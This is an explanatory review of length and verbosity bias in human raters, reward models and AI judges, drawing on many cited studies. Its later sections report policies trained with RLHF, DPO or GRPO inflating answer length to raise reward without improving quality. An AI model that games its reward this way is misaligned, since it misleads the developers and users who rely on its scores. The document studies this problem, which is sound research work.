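A rater who applies the presumption of relevance to a chatbot's answer may expect every part to be worth reading, and give the answer credit for material whose point isn't obvious. For example, the rater may not see why the answer includes a remark about experimenting, but assume it helps somebody.

This expectation is reasonable if longer texts contain more. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) tested that in *When More Words Say Less*, using descriptions of 5,000 photographs. They measured how specific each description was by how well an image-matching model could use it to pick out the right photograph from all the others. Longer captions written by people tended to be more specific, though the effect was small. Among descriptions that GPT-4o-mini had written or reworded, the relation vanished or slightly reversed. So trusting length may fail with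 a chatbot, even though it works tolerably well with human writers.

Kapur and colleagues also tested which descriptions people prefer. For one photograph, the human caption was "There are three girls playing a video game together." GPT-4o-mini wrote a wordy version with no new information, which described "a total of three girls who are engaged in the activity" of playing. It also combined five people's captions into an informative version, which added that the girls were sitting next to each other and using Nintendo Wii wheels. Thirty people saw pairs of descriptions and chose the one they would want if they couldn't see the picture. They clearly preferred the informative versions to wordy ones of matching length.

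So people don't prefer a description just because it is longer. But the instructions had warned them that a long description might contain less information than a short one. The researchers added the warning because raters are known to use length as a shortcut. The instructions also asked people to imagine needing the description themselves, which raters of chatbot answers don't always do. The experiment shows that people can look past length when prompted, but it is weaker evidence of what they do unprompted.

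The presumption of relevance predicts only that readers will look for a point in the extra words, not that they will find a flattering one. Readers in the experiment by Pulapura and colleagues took unrequested reasons as a sign that the speaker expected disapproval, and a rater who saw a similar sign of doubt in the padding might mark the answer down. The explanation works best when combined with skimming, because a reader who hasn't read the last paragraph can assume it was useful.

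### Detail as a sign of competence

Raters may also treat detail as evidence that the writer knows the subject, though direct evidence for this is thin. *Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) applies Grice's maxims to chatbots and quotes an earlier paper's remark that models write wordy answers to "give the impression of expertise". That remark describes how the answers sound but doesn't show that raters believe them.

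If raters treat detail as a stand-in for competence, it should matter less to those who can judge the content themselves. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test because its raters were practising attorneys, who compared legal work such as memos, checklists and draft clauses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each piece at three quality levels (intermediate, good and excellent), which the researchers controlled through the prompt. The attorneys preferred the better of two documents 66.9% of the time. Unfortunately, the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs.

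The researchers therefore ran a follow-up in which the weaker document was longer. They kept the excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version would have about 1,300. Twelve of the attorneys judged 300 of these new pairs, each matched to a pair they had seen before. The excellent document won 43.7% of the new comparisons, down from 70.3% of the original ones.

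The attorneys favoured longer documents despite their legal training. They may have taken length as a sign of diligence, understandably, since an omission can be expensive in their profession. They may also have found more of value in the longer versions.

The attorneys seem to have responded more to which document was longer than to what the extra words contained. In the original comparisons, the better document won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs closest in length and 65.7% in the quarter furthest apart, where the gap was over 960 words. If the extra content had persuaded the attorneys, several hundred more words of it would probably have persuaded more of them.

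### Perhaps the longer answers were better

When a longer answer is better, a rater who prefers it is judging correctly, so raters' preference for length may not always need the special explanation that the discussion so far assumes. Zhao and colleagues, whose method tries to remove the link between score and length, note that people sometimes explicitly ask for more detail.

Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two influences in the attorneys' choices. They assumed that a preference has a part $L$, which depends on length and changes sign when the lengths are reversed, and a part $Q$, which stays the same:

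$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $L = 0.133$, and adding them gives $Q = 0.070$. On this model, length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage of 20 percentage points.

The researchers warn against reading $L$ as pure bias. The new documents weren't padded copies of the old ones, and a model writing 1,300 words instead of 700 may well include more useful analysis. The split is also imprecise. The 95% interval for $Q$, the part that doesn't depend on length, runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so $Q$ could be tiny or as large as the estimate for $L$.

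Attorneys from the same pool also scored documents against criteria written by legal experts, which included deductions for irrelevant material. The better and longer document scored higher only 54.2% of the time. This could be because the criteria missed the qualities that made the longer documents good, or because the attorneys gave credit for length itself when they compared whole documents, and the data fit both explanations.

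Medicine provides clearer evidence that longer answers can win without being better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with the answers' scores on criteria that matter for patient safety. The winning answers were systematically longer, but answers that won more often tended to score worse on the safety criteria.

Preferences don't favour length in every task. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on Anthropic's labels for harmlessness, where the best reply to a dangerous request may be a short refusal. This model's scores correlated with length at about −0.3, so the direction of a reward model's length bias depends on the labels used to train it.

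### Is the fault in the labels or in the learning?

If raters choose longer answers because they skim, or because they mistake length for content or competence, the labels themselves are biased. A reward model that learned those labels perfectly would still be biased, and a more capable one would reproduce the bias more accurately. If raters choose longer answers because those answers cover more needs or are simply better, the labels are defensible, and the error is that the reward model has learned to favour length instead of useful content.

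Singhal and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these possibilities. They removed training pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost at every size of length difference, so length alone could no longer predict the winner. If the labels' bias towards longer answers were the only cause, a reward model trained on the balanced data should have lost its correlation with length and kept most of its accuracy.

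| Dataset | Correlation before → after balancing | Accuracy before → after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

The three datasets gave three different results. With Stack, the correlation disappeared and the model still predicted the votes fairly well, so it must have learned something besides length. With WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the model lost nearly all of its ability to predict the raters' choices, so most of what it had learned from them seems to have been length.

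With RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so the imbalance in the labels can't have been the main cause. The model may have learned to reward something that usually accompanies length, such as engagement with the question. Balancing the word counts wouldn't remove that, and it isn't clear that it should be removed.

Another of their experiments suggests more directly that the length bias comes partly from how the model learns. They kept all the original pairs and added a quarter as many new ones. In each new pair, the winner was an answer that had lost its original comparison, and the loser was an answer to a completely different prompt. A model can get these pairs right by checking whether the answer is about the question at all, which is the crudest form of Grice's maxim of Relation. The correlation with length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67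 to 0.43 on RLCD. Accuracy stayed the same on RLCD and rose slightly on the other two.

Since the original labels were all still in the data, much of the correlation with length must have come from how easy length was to learn. The model relied less on length when another easy feature was available. This is the best evidence that reward models amplify a weak cue, and it fits the finding that they learn very little from most pairs.

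*Patterning in Practice* (2026) suggests that length is still the most visible of these easy features, though far from the only one. Its method weights each training pair to make the reward model less biased. Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer tended to get lower weights, and no other surface feature correlated more strongly with the weights. But the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in length account for about 5% of the variation in the weights.

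Both faults can easily exist together, and for human raters the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. The best-supported reasons for raters' real but modest preference for longer answers are that they fear omissions and have to judge on behalf of strangers. Neither is a failing in the rater. There is good evidence that raters skim, but nobody has shown that skimming causes the preference. The idea that raters mistake detail for competence is plausible, but mostly lacks other support.

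The balance may be different when a language model does the labelling, as in most popular open datasets. *PRIMEAPE* found that GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers exceeded that of human judges by 11.3 percentage points, although two smaller models favoured length slightly less than people did. When people called a tie but a model picked a winner, the model chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. A reward model trained on such labels can learn to prefer longer answers from pairs that people judged to be ties.

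## Controlled tests of reward models and AI judges

Longer answers are sometimes better, so a reward model that prefers them in ordinary data may be right. To test whether length itself affects the score, researchers change an answer's length, keep everything else as constant as they can, and compare the scores. They run the same tests on AI judges, which are language models that developers use to compare or grade answers.

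In one design, a language model lengthens an answer without changing its content. If the reward model prefers the longer version, better content can't be the reason. In the other, researchers pair a correct answer with a wrong one and vary the length of the correct one. A reward model without length bias should pick the correct answer equally often, whatever its length.

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which other researchers lengthened lists, such as examples of round fruits, by repeating some of the items. GPT-4 judged the padded list better less than 10% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude did so more than 90% of the time. Repeating items guarantees that the extra words add no information, but chatbots rarely pad their answers so crudely. A more realistic test would use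 rewritten answers, which are harder to control.

### What else a rewrite changes

Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change only one feature of a text. They tested this by adding typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, a feature that shouldn't matter. A reward model scored one of these reviews, beginning "It wsa great", at −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Anyone comparing the two versions would conclude that the reward model dislikes opening vowels.

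They solved this by rewriting the text a second time to restore the original feature. The review then began "It was great", still without typos, and scored −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites' scores is zero, which is correct. For length, this means comparing a lengthened answer with one that the model has lengthened and then shortened again, instead of with the original.

Reber and colleagues applied this method to leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They concluded that reported length bias may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons.

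The method assumes that accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. That is reasonable for typos, which GPT-4o fixes either way. But a model asked to lengthen an answer tends to add facts, and a model asked to shorten it tends to remove them, so these changes don't cancel. The measured effect of length can then include the value of the added facts.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses this method, and one of its examples shows the problem. The short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. GPT-4o, prompted to change only the length, wrote a longer version that also mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, and that turns stronger muscles into "muscular fortification". A judge could therefore prefer the longer version because of the added details, or reject it because of the wording.

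Automatic checks can catch some of these failures. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models with rewritten answers, requires rewrites of mathematics and code to keep every number from the original. A similar rule would protect the "six" in the egg answer, but it would still allow a rewrite to drop "starting from boiling water".

### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people on five features. For each feature, GPT-4o produced two answers to each of 100 questions, one with much more of the feature than the other. Four reward models scored the answers, and three people judged each pair.

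The reward models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, but people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. In ordinary preference data, people lean slightly towards longer answers, but those answers often say more. Here the two answers said roughly the same things. The participants also had to explain each choice in writing, so they probably read more carefully than most raters.

The raters often disagreed with one another about length, though, and only about one verdict in six was unanimous. The study's agreement score, which counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a split verdict as two-thirds, was 71.9% for length, the lowest of the five features. The average preference for shorter answers is still informative, but we shouldn't put much weight on how often a reward model disagreed with the majority on individual pairs.

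The gap between reward models and people varied a lot between features:

- **Jargon:** Reward models preferred the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.
- **Vagueness:** Reward models preferred the vaguer answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. The human judges here were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expertise.
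- **Lists:** Reward models strongly preferred answers formatted as lists, choosing them 89.5% of the time, but so did people.
- **Flattery:** Reward models preferred the more agreeable answer slightly less often than people did. The AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) preferred it roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

A reward model's strong preference for a feature therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's preferences differ from people's. Compared with human preferences, these models have a problem with length, jargon and vagueness, but not with lists.

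### Correct answers made longer

*One Bias After Another* uses school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, so there is no dispute about which answer is better. The researchers had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct solution and one wrong one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The researchers then asked the same model to make each correct solution much more verbose, which raised the average length of the correct solutions to 477 words.

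Five reward models scored all three solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |
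| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, did no better than chance at picking the correct solution from a pair of similar length. Its accuracy rose to 83.7% when the correct solution was much longer, although the mathematics was meant to be unchanged, because it was mostly picking the longer solution. A benchmark whose correct answers tended to be longer would make the model look competent.

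The four newer reward models were much better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, but all of them did worse when the correct solution was verbose, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell almost to chance.

### Have newer reward models been overcorrected?

The developers of the newer reward models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* concludes that such efforts can go too far and produce the opposite bias.

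Some penalty for padding is reasonable, because a student gains little from reading 477 words if 171 would do. But a padded correct solution is still better than a wrong one. Suppose a reward model scores a correct solution 4 points above a wrong one on an easy problem, but only 0.5 points above it on a hard one. Deducting 1 point from each correct solution for padding would reverse the hard comparison but not the easy one. The fall from 81.2% to 56.2% means that, on balance, something about the verbose solutions reversed the verdict on a quarter of the problems, which is too many if the cause was length.

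But length may not be the only cause. The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and "additional context", so the extra words weren't just padding. The researchers checked the solutions before a model with 8 billion parameters rewrote them, and the model could easily have added mistakes or digressions.

To investigate the cause, they found a direction in each reward model's internal state that separated verbose solutions from concise ones. Removing it raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and hardly changed its accuracy on concise ones. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. So most of the effect seems to come from one fairly simple signal. That signal could include anything the rewrites had in common, such as a chattier style, but is unlikely to consist of scattered arithmetic mistakes.

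The penalty did not appear in another test, in which the researchers sampled 64 solutions to each mathematics problem without asking for any particular length. Among solutions to the same problem, the newer reward models' scores had almost no correlation with length (between −0.02 and 0.03). On general requests, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.13. These reward models therefore seem to give lower scores to solutions that a model has deliberately inflated, but not to ordinary solutions that happen to be longer.

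These reward models, especially AllenAI-Llama-8B, can fairly be called "overcorrected" in how they treat padded mathematics, but this hasn't been shown for newer reward models in general. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested also came after researchers had identified length bias, and they still favoured longer answers to everyday questions.

### Verbosity bias in AI judges

Saito and colleagues proposed one of the first measures of verbosity bias in AI judges, using people's choices as the standard:

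$$P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose longer}).$$

A positive score means the judge disagrees with people more often when people prefer the shorter answer. On Anthropic's preference data, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. By the same formula, the standard reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained would score 0.21.

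This measure has the advantage of not penalising a judge for preferring a longer answer when people reasonably prefer it too. For the same reason, a judge that perfectly copied people's own length bias would go unpenalised, with a score of zero.

Even a perfect judge can score above zero if the human labels contain mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and raters pick the worse answer a quarter of the time. Raters will then choose the shorter answer in 45% of pairs, and a third of those choices will be wrong. They will choose the longer answer in the other 55%, and 18% of those choices will be wrong. A judge that is always right would therefore score 0.15, the difference between the two error rates. GPT-4's 0.328 is probably too large to explain this way, but part of it may reflect raters' mistakes.

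Newer studies disagree about how much of the bias remains, partly because they test for it differently. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on pairs in which one answer was padded with filler and on pairs in which one answer was cut short. All five correctly preferred the complete answer to the truncated one at least 88% of the time. On the filler pairs, two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the concise one. A judge that always picked the longer answer would get every truncated pair right, so only the filler pairs can reveal that bias.

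*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of questions, and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in every one. The paper warns against generalising from its single set of instructions and its measure of length. That caution seems wise, because GPT-4o-mini had the largest bias in this study, at 0.010, yet its preference for longer answers in *PRIMEAPE* was clearly stronger than people's.

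In October 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reported a verbosity bias in all five of the current language-model judges it tested. The same judges showed almost none of the older tendency to favour an answer because of its position. The test apparently made the better answer in each pair more verbose, so a changed verdict could mean that the judge penalised the extra words. If so, these judges may share the problem that the newer reward models had with padded mathematics.

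### Information mass

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Zhengyu Hu and colleagues, splits the quality a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. It argues that AI judges prefer longer answers mainly because of their information mass, and tests the two parts separately.

To test desirability, the researchers had GPT-4 write flawed answers with about the same information mass as its normal ones. When GPT-4 acted as the judge, it preferred the normal answers. It also preferred a normal answer to the same answer pasted three times in a row, so extra length alone wasn't enough to make it prefer an answer.

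To test information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers and compared them with normal ones. GPT-4 chose the concise answer in 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed one in 65.8%. People chose similarly, picking the concise answer in 10.8% and the detailed one in 61.6%. Ten reward models all gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise ones the lowest. As with the photograph descriptions, people seem to like extra length when it adds information and, judging by Bharadwaj and colleagues' results, to dislike it when it doesn't.

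Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for answers in five ranges of length, and compared each set with normal answers averaging 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Average information mass | Preferred to the normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

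Answers in the longest range had over six times as many words as those in the shortest, but only a quarter more information mass. GPT-4's preference peaked at around 700 words and then fell slightly, even though information mass kept rising. The researchers suggest that very long answers lose desirability, for example by becoming less consistent.

Information mass doesn't depend on what the reader wants to know. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 picked an answer of over 500 words, while people picked a much shorter one. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so a response can remove at most one bit of uncertainty about it. But remarks about context, tone and respectful debate can increase the response's information mass without limit.

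A user who has to moderate a forum might want those remarks, but one who only wants a verdict would not. Grice's maxims of Quantity imply that the two users should get different answers because their purposes differ. But if they type the same question, any given answer has the same information mass for both. Hu and colleagues' definition mentions the judge, but their calculation has no term for the reader's purpose.

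Desirability implicitly includes some of what is missing, namely relevance, which Grice thought might fully explain what is wrong with saying too much. The prompt for verbose answers asked for broad, unrelated details, and the paper counts the resulting fault as low desirability. Desirability is supposed to be independent of length, but adding irrelevant details makes an answer both longer and less desirable, so the two parts of the split aren't really independent.

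### Can models recognise excess?

A reward model can penalise length without detecting which words are unnecessary. In the mathematics test, a simple classifier could separate verbose solutions from concise ones almost perfectly using the newer reward models' internal states. But the verbose solutions were nearly three times as long, so a word count would have worked about as well.

*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing excess itself. It expands a 1996 test for children into 2,250 short dialogues, each with a question and two possible answers, only one of which follows a given maxim. For example, someone asked about their best friend might add "He goes to my school" or "He wears clothes." Both additions are short and presumably true, but the second tells the listener nothing worth knowing. A language model passes if it gives the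 answer that follows the maxim a higher probability, adjusted for length.

The researchers tested small models trained on limited text, along with OLMo-1B, which has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The table gives average accuracy, where guessing would score 0.50.

| | Say enough | Avoid redundancy | Be truthful | Be relevant | Be polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on under 10 million tokens | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
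| Models trained on under 100 million tokens | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Children aged about six or seven | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The two Quantity maxims, on saying enough and avoiding redundancy, were the hardest for the small models. When trained on the least data, those models did no better than guessing. OLMo-1B did far better and beat the children on both maxims, though only eight children were tested. Current reward models start from language models that are larger than OLMo-1B or trained on far more text than the small models, so most of them can probably recognise that a remark like "He wears clothes" is pointless.

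Recognising such a remark doesn't guarantee that a reward model will penalise it. The test measured which answer a language model assigned a higher probability, and training on preference pairs could make a reward model ignore or even reverse that distinction. The dialogues also include no background about the speakers. Askari and colleagues point out that "He wears clothes" would be useful if everyone else were naked, and suggest adding contexts that make the odd answer appropriate. Researchers could test reward models the same way by keeping both egg answers fixed, with and without the sentence about altitude, and changing only whether the cook says they live in La Paz or Rotterdam.

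## Training runs in which models exploit length

Human labellers prefer longer answers only slightly, and some newer reward models show almost no preference for length in some tests. Yet answers can double in length when developers train policies on rewards like these.

### How a small weight becomes a large shift

Suppose a reward model adds a small bonus $w$ for every token, on top of a score for everything else about the answer. If the rest of the score has nothing to do with length, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of an answer of length $L$ by an extra factor of $e^{wL/\beta}$. If the starting model's answers to a prompt also have normally distributed lengths, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

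$$e^{-(L-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}\times e^{wL/\beta}\;\propto\; e^{-(L-\mu-w\sigma^2/\beta)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

This is another normal distribution with the same spread, but its mean is higher by $w\sigma^2/\beta$.

With a bonus of 0.002 per token, a standard deviation of 50 tokens and a KL coefficient of 0.04, the average answer grows by $0.002 \times 2500 / 0.04$, or 125 tokens. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same bonus gives an answer that is 50 tokens longer a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison, other things being equal. Hardly anyone would notice such a small preference in a set of labels, but after training, the average answer is longer than 99% of the answers the starting model would have written.

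The KL penalty limits this growth. When answers grow by 125 tokens, the penalty subtracts 0.125 from the training objective, but the length bonus adds 0.25, for a net gain of 0.125. Beyond that point, each extra token increases the penalty by more than the 0.002 it adds to the bonus.

The shift also depends on the variance, so doubling the standard deviation to 100 tokens would raise the shift to 500 tokens. We should therefore expect answers to lengthen most on open-ended questions, where a model might write a paragraph or a page.

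The calculation assumes that the bonus stays the same at every length, that length is unrelated to the rest of the score, and that training reaches the optimum. Real runs usually stop short of the optimum, and a bonus that shrinks in longer answers would also reduce the shift.

Assuming that lengths are normally distributed can make the estimate too low. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred replies in Anthropic's dialogue data have a mean of 80 tokens, a median of 57 and a standard deviation of 74. That is close to an exponential distribution, which has a long tail. If the answers to a single prompt had that distribution, the bonus in the example would grow faster than the tail thins out, and only a cap on length would stop the growth. But these figures combine many prompts, and the answers to any one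 prompt probably vary less. The 125-token figure therefore illustrates how sensitive the policy is to a small bias and isn't a forecast.

### The founding study

Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on each of their three reward models, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and a KL coefficient of 0.04. Each policy started from a 7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. Answers grew longer on all three datasets.

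| Dataset | Average tokens before → after | Reward gain | Gain among answers of similar length | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

To calculate the last two columns, the researchers grouped the answers by length in 20-token ranges. Within each group, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained policy's. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to groups with more answers.

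Suppose short answers always score 0 and long ones always score 1. If the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8. But neither group's average changes, so the gain among answers of similar length is zero. The WebGPT result was close to this extreme.

The 2% is rough, because the trained policy wrote few WebGPT answers as short as the starting model's. The researchers therefore repeated the run with a KL coefficient three times as large, which kept the average answer to 120 tokens. The reward then rose by only 0.20, and 15% of that gain remained among answers of similar length.

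On Stack, the dataset of technical questions, the policy had less room to gain reward by writing longer answers. The starting model's answers already averaged 203 tokens, and the researchers cut answers off at about 256. The trained policy's answers averaged 257 tokens, which suggests that nearly all of them ran to the limit.

The policy improved its WebGPT score almost entirely by writing more, but this measure can't show that the other 98% of the gain was undeserved. If the longer answers contained more useful facts, a reward for those facts would mostly disappear from a comparison between answers of similar length.

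Whether reinforcement learning lengthens answers depends on the reward. Length didn't increase when Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on their harmlessness reward model, which tended to score shorter answers higher.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length. An answer scored 1 if it had exactly the target number of tokens, and less the further it was from the target. They had simulated raters, built from OpenAI models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. As a further check, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

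| Dataset | Learned reward | Length alone | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118 tokens) | 48% (141 tokens) |
| Stack | 58% (257 tokens) | 59% (252 tokens) | 57% (249 tokens) |
| RLCD | 63% (94 tokens) | 64% (98 tokens) | 52% (117 tokens) |

The percentages show how often the judges preferred each set of answers to the starting model's. By this measure, the learned rewards were almost no better than a target length.

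However, the judges may also have favoured longer answers. If so, they would prefer both trained policies to the starting model even if neither had improved, and the two could get similar scores for that reason alone. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about how useful the answers were to people.

On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest-of-eight answers were longer than those from the policy trained on length alone, but the judges favoured them much less, which suggests that the judgements depended on more than length. On Stack, these answers did nearly as well as either policy, so length bias could explain most of that result.

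Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped because repetitive text would have moved the policy too far from the starting model, so the policy may have had to find more natural ways to write at length, such as adding description. When they removed the penalty, the length-only policy wrote longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 53% and 51% of comparisons.

On WebGPT, answers from the model trained on the learned reward were also almost twice as long as those from the model trained on length alone, but their win rate was only two percentage points higher. The judges seem to have put very little value on most of the extra length, even though they may have been biased in favour of longer answers.

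### Newer models

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found the same kind of growth in much more capable models. They trained two Qwen3 models, with hidden reasoning switched off, on requests from a public chatbot-comparison site, then tested them on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. In both tests, an AI judge compares a model's answers to a set of requests with a reference model's answers. The AlpacaEval score corrects for answer length, but the Arena-Hard score in this study didn't.

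| Model | Arena-Hard tokens | Arena-Hard score | AlpacaEval tokens | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,171 → 2,343 | 77.2 → 90.6 | 778 → 1,670 | 50.2 → 53.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,139 → 2,374 | 66.6 → 85.8 | 737 → 1,993 | 40.1 → 33.9 |

The 8-billion-parameter model improved on both Arena-Hard and the length-corrected test, so it probably learned something besides length. The smaller model gained 19 points on Arena-Hard but got worse on the length-corrected test, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have thought the training a great success. Neither model's gains required longer answers, since a version of the training that scaled down rewards for longer answers scored at least as well with answers close to the original length.

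The training method may have made the growth worse. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to each prompt, eight in this case. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the eight answers are equally good and differ only in a bonus of $w$ per token. The signal for answer $i$ is then

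$$\frac{wL_i - w\bar{L}}{w\,\sigma_L} = \frac{L_i-\bar{L}}{\sigma_L},$$

where $\bar{L}$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's lengths. The weight $w$ cancels out, so a tiny preference for length pushes the policy as hard as a large one. In practice, answers also differ in quality, which dilutes the effect. The KL coefficient in these runs was only 0.001, so the KL penalty probably did little to limit length either.

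This could help explain how a reward model that looks nearly unbiased produces a verbose policy. The reward model in these runs came from the Skywork series, and *One Bias After Another* found almost no correlation between score and length when Skywork models scored ordinary mathematics solutions.

The Chinese AI company MiniMax had a similar problem when it trained its M1 model in 2025. For tasks such as creative writing, which have no single correct answer, MiniMax used a generative reward model, a language model that judges whether an answer is worse than, similar to or better than a reference answer. MiniMax had trained this judge on answers of many lengths and on examples designed to expose its weaknesses. Even so, length bias often appeared during M1's training despite checks beforehand. MiniMax therefore monitored answer length throughout training and recalibrated the judge whenever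 answers grew longer without getting better.

Tests before training can miss a reward model's bias because they use answers written by existing models. During training, the policy produces new kinds of answers, and the algorithm reinforces whichever score well. A reward model could score every answer in its test set without bias and still overrate a style that none of them used.

Answers don't always get longer during training, and when they do, the cause isn't always exploitation. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that answers grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900 on both, whichever AI grader supplied the reward. Those runs had no effective KL penalty, and the paper notes that its data can't distinguish useful elaboration from exploitation. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median answer got shorter as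 two models trained on rewards from a verifier.

### Growth without a reward model

Answers also grow longer under direct preference optimization (DPO). Park and colleagues used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. In both datasets, the preferred answers were on average only three or four tokens longer than the rejected ones, yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$ produced longer answers, as the formula for the shift predicts.

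On the dialogues, answers nearly doubled in length during the first tenth of a pass through the data. GPT-4's preference for the model's answers peaked at that point, but the answers kept getting longer and moving further from the starting model's.

Park and colleagues then examined DPO's implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the policy's own answers. They concluded that DPO exploits length in unfamiliar text, much as a policy exploits a separate reward model.

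Some of this correlation would exist even if the policy had no preference for length. The implicit reward adds up how much more likely each token has become, and on text the policy writes, each token adds a positive amount on average. If every token were 1% more likely than before, a 50-token answer would gain about 0.5 on the log scale and a 500-token answer about 5. The doubling in answer length is therefore stronger evidence than the correlation.

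Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO's objective itself favours length. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers usually have much lower probabilities. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the sensitivity of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ to their two probabilities has the ratio

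$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_w)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_l)}\right| = \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi(y_w)}.$$

When the preferred answer is longer, this ratio is usually large, and Liu and colleagues infer that training mainly makes the long answer more likely. When the preferred answer is shorter, they infer that training mainly makes the long answer less likely, which doesn't necessarily make short answers more likely.

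The derivation is correct, but the inference from it is doubtful. A given change to the network alters a very small probability by a correspondingly small amount, and this cancels the ratio. The loss is equally sensitive to the log-probabilities of both answers. A long answer may still have more influence on training because it contains more tokens, but that doesn't follow from the ratio.

In the same paper's experiments, DPO lengthened answers on AlpacaEval in all six model settings, by 8% to 41%, although one of the six models wrote shorter answers on another benchmark.

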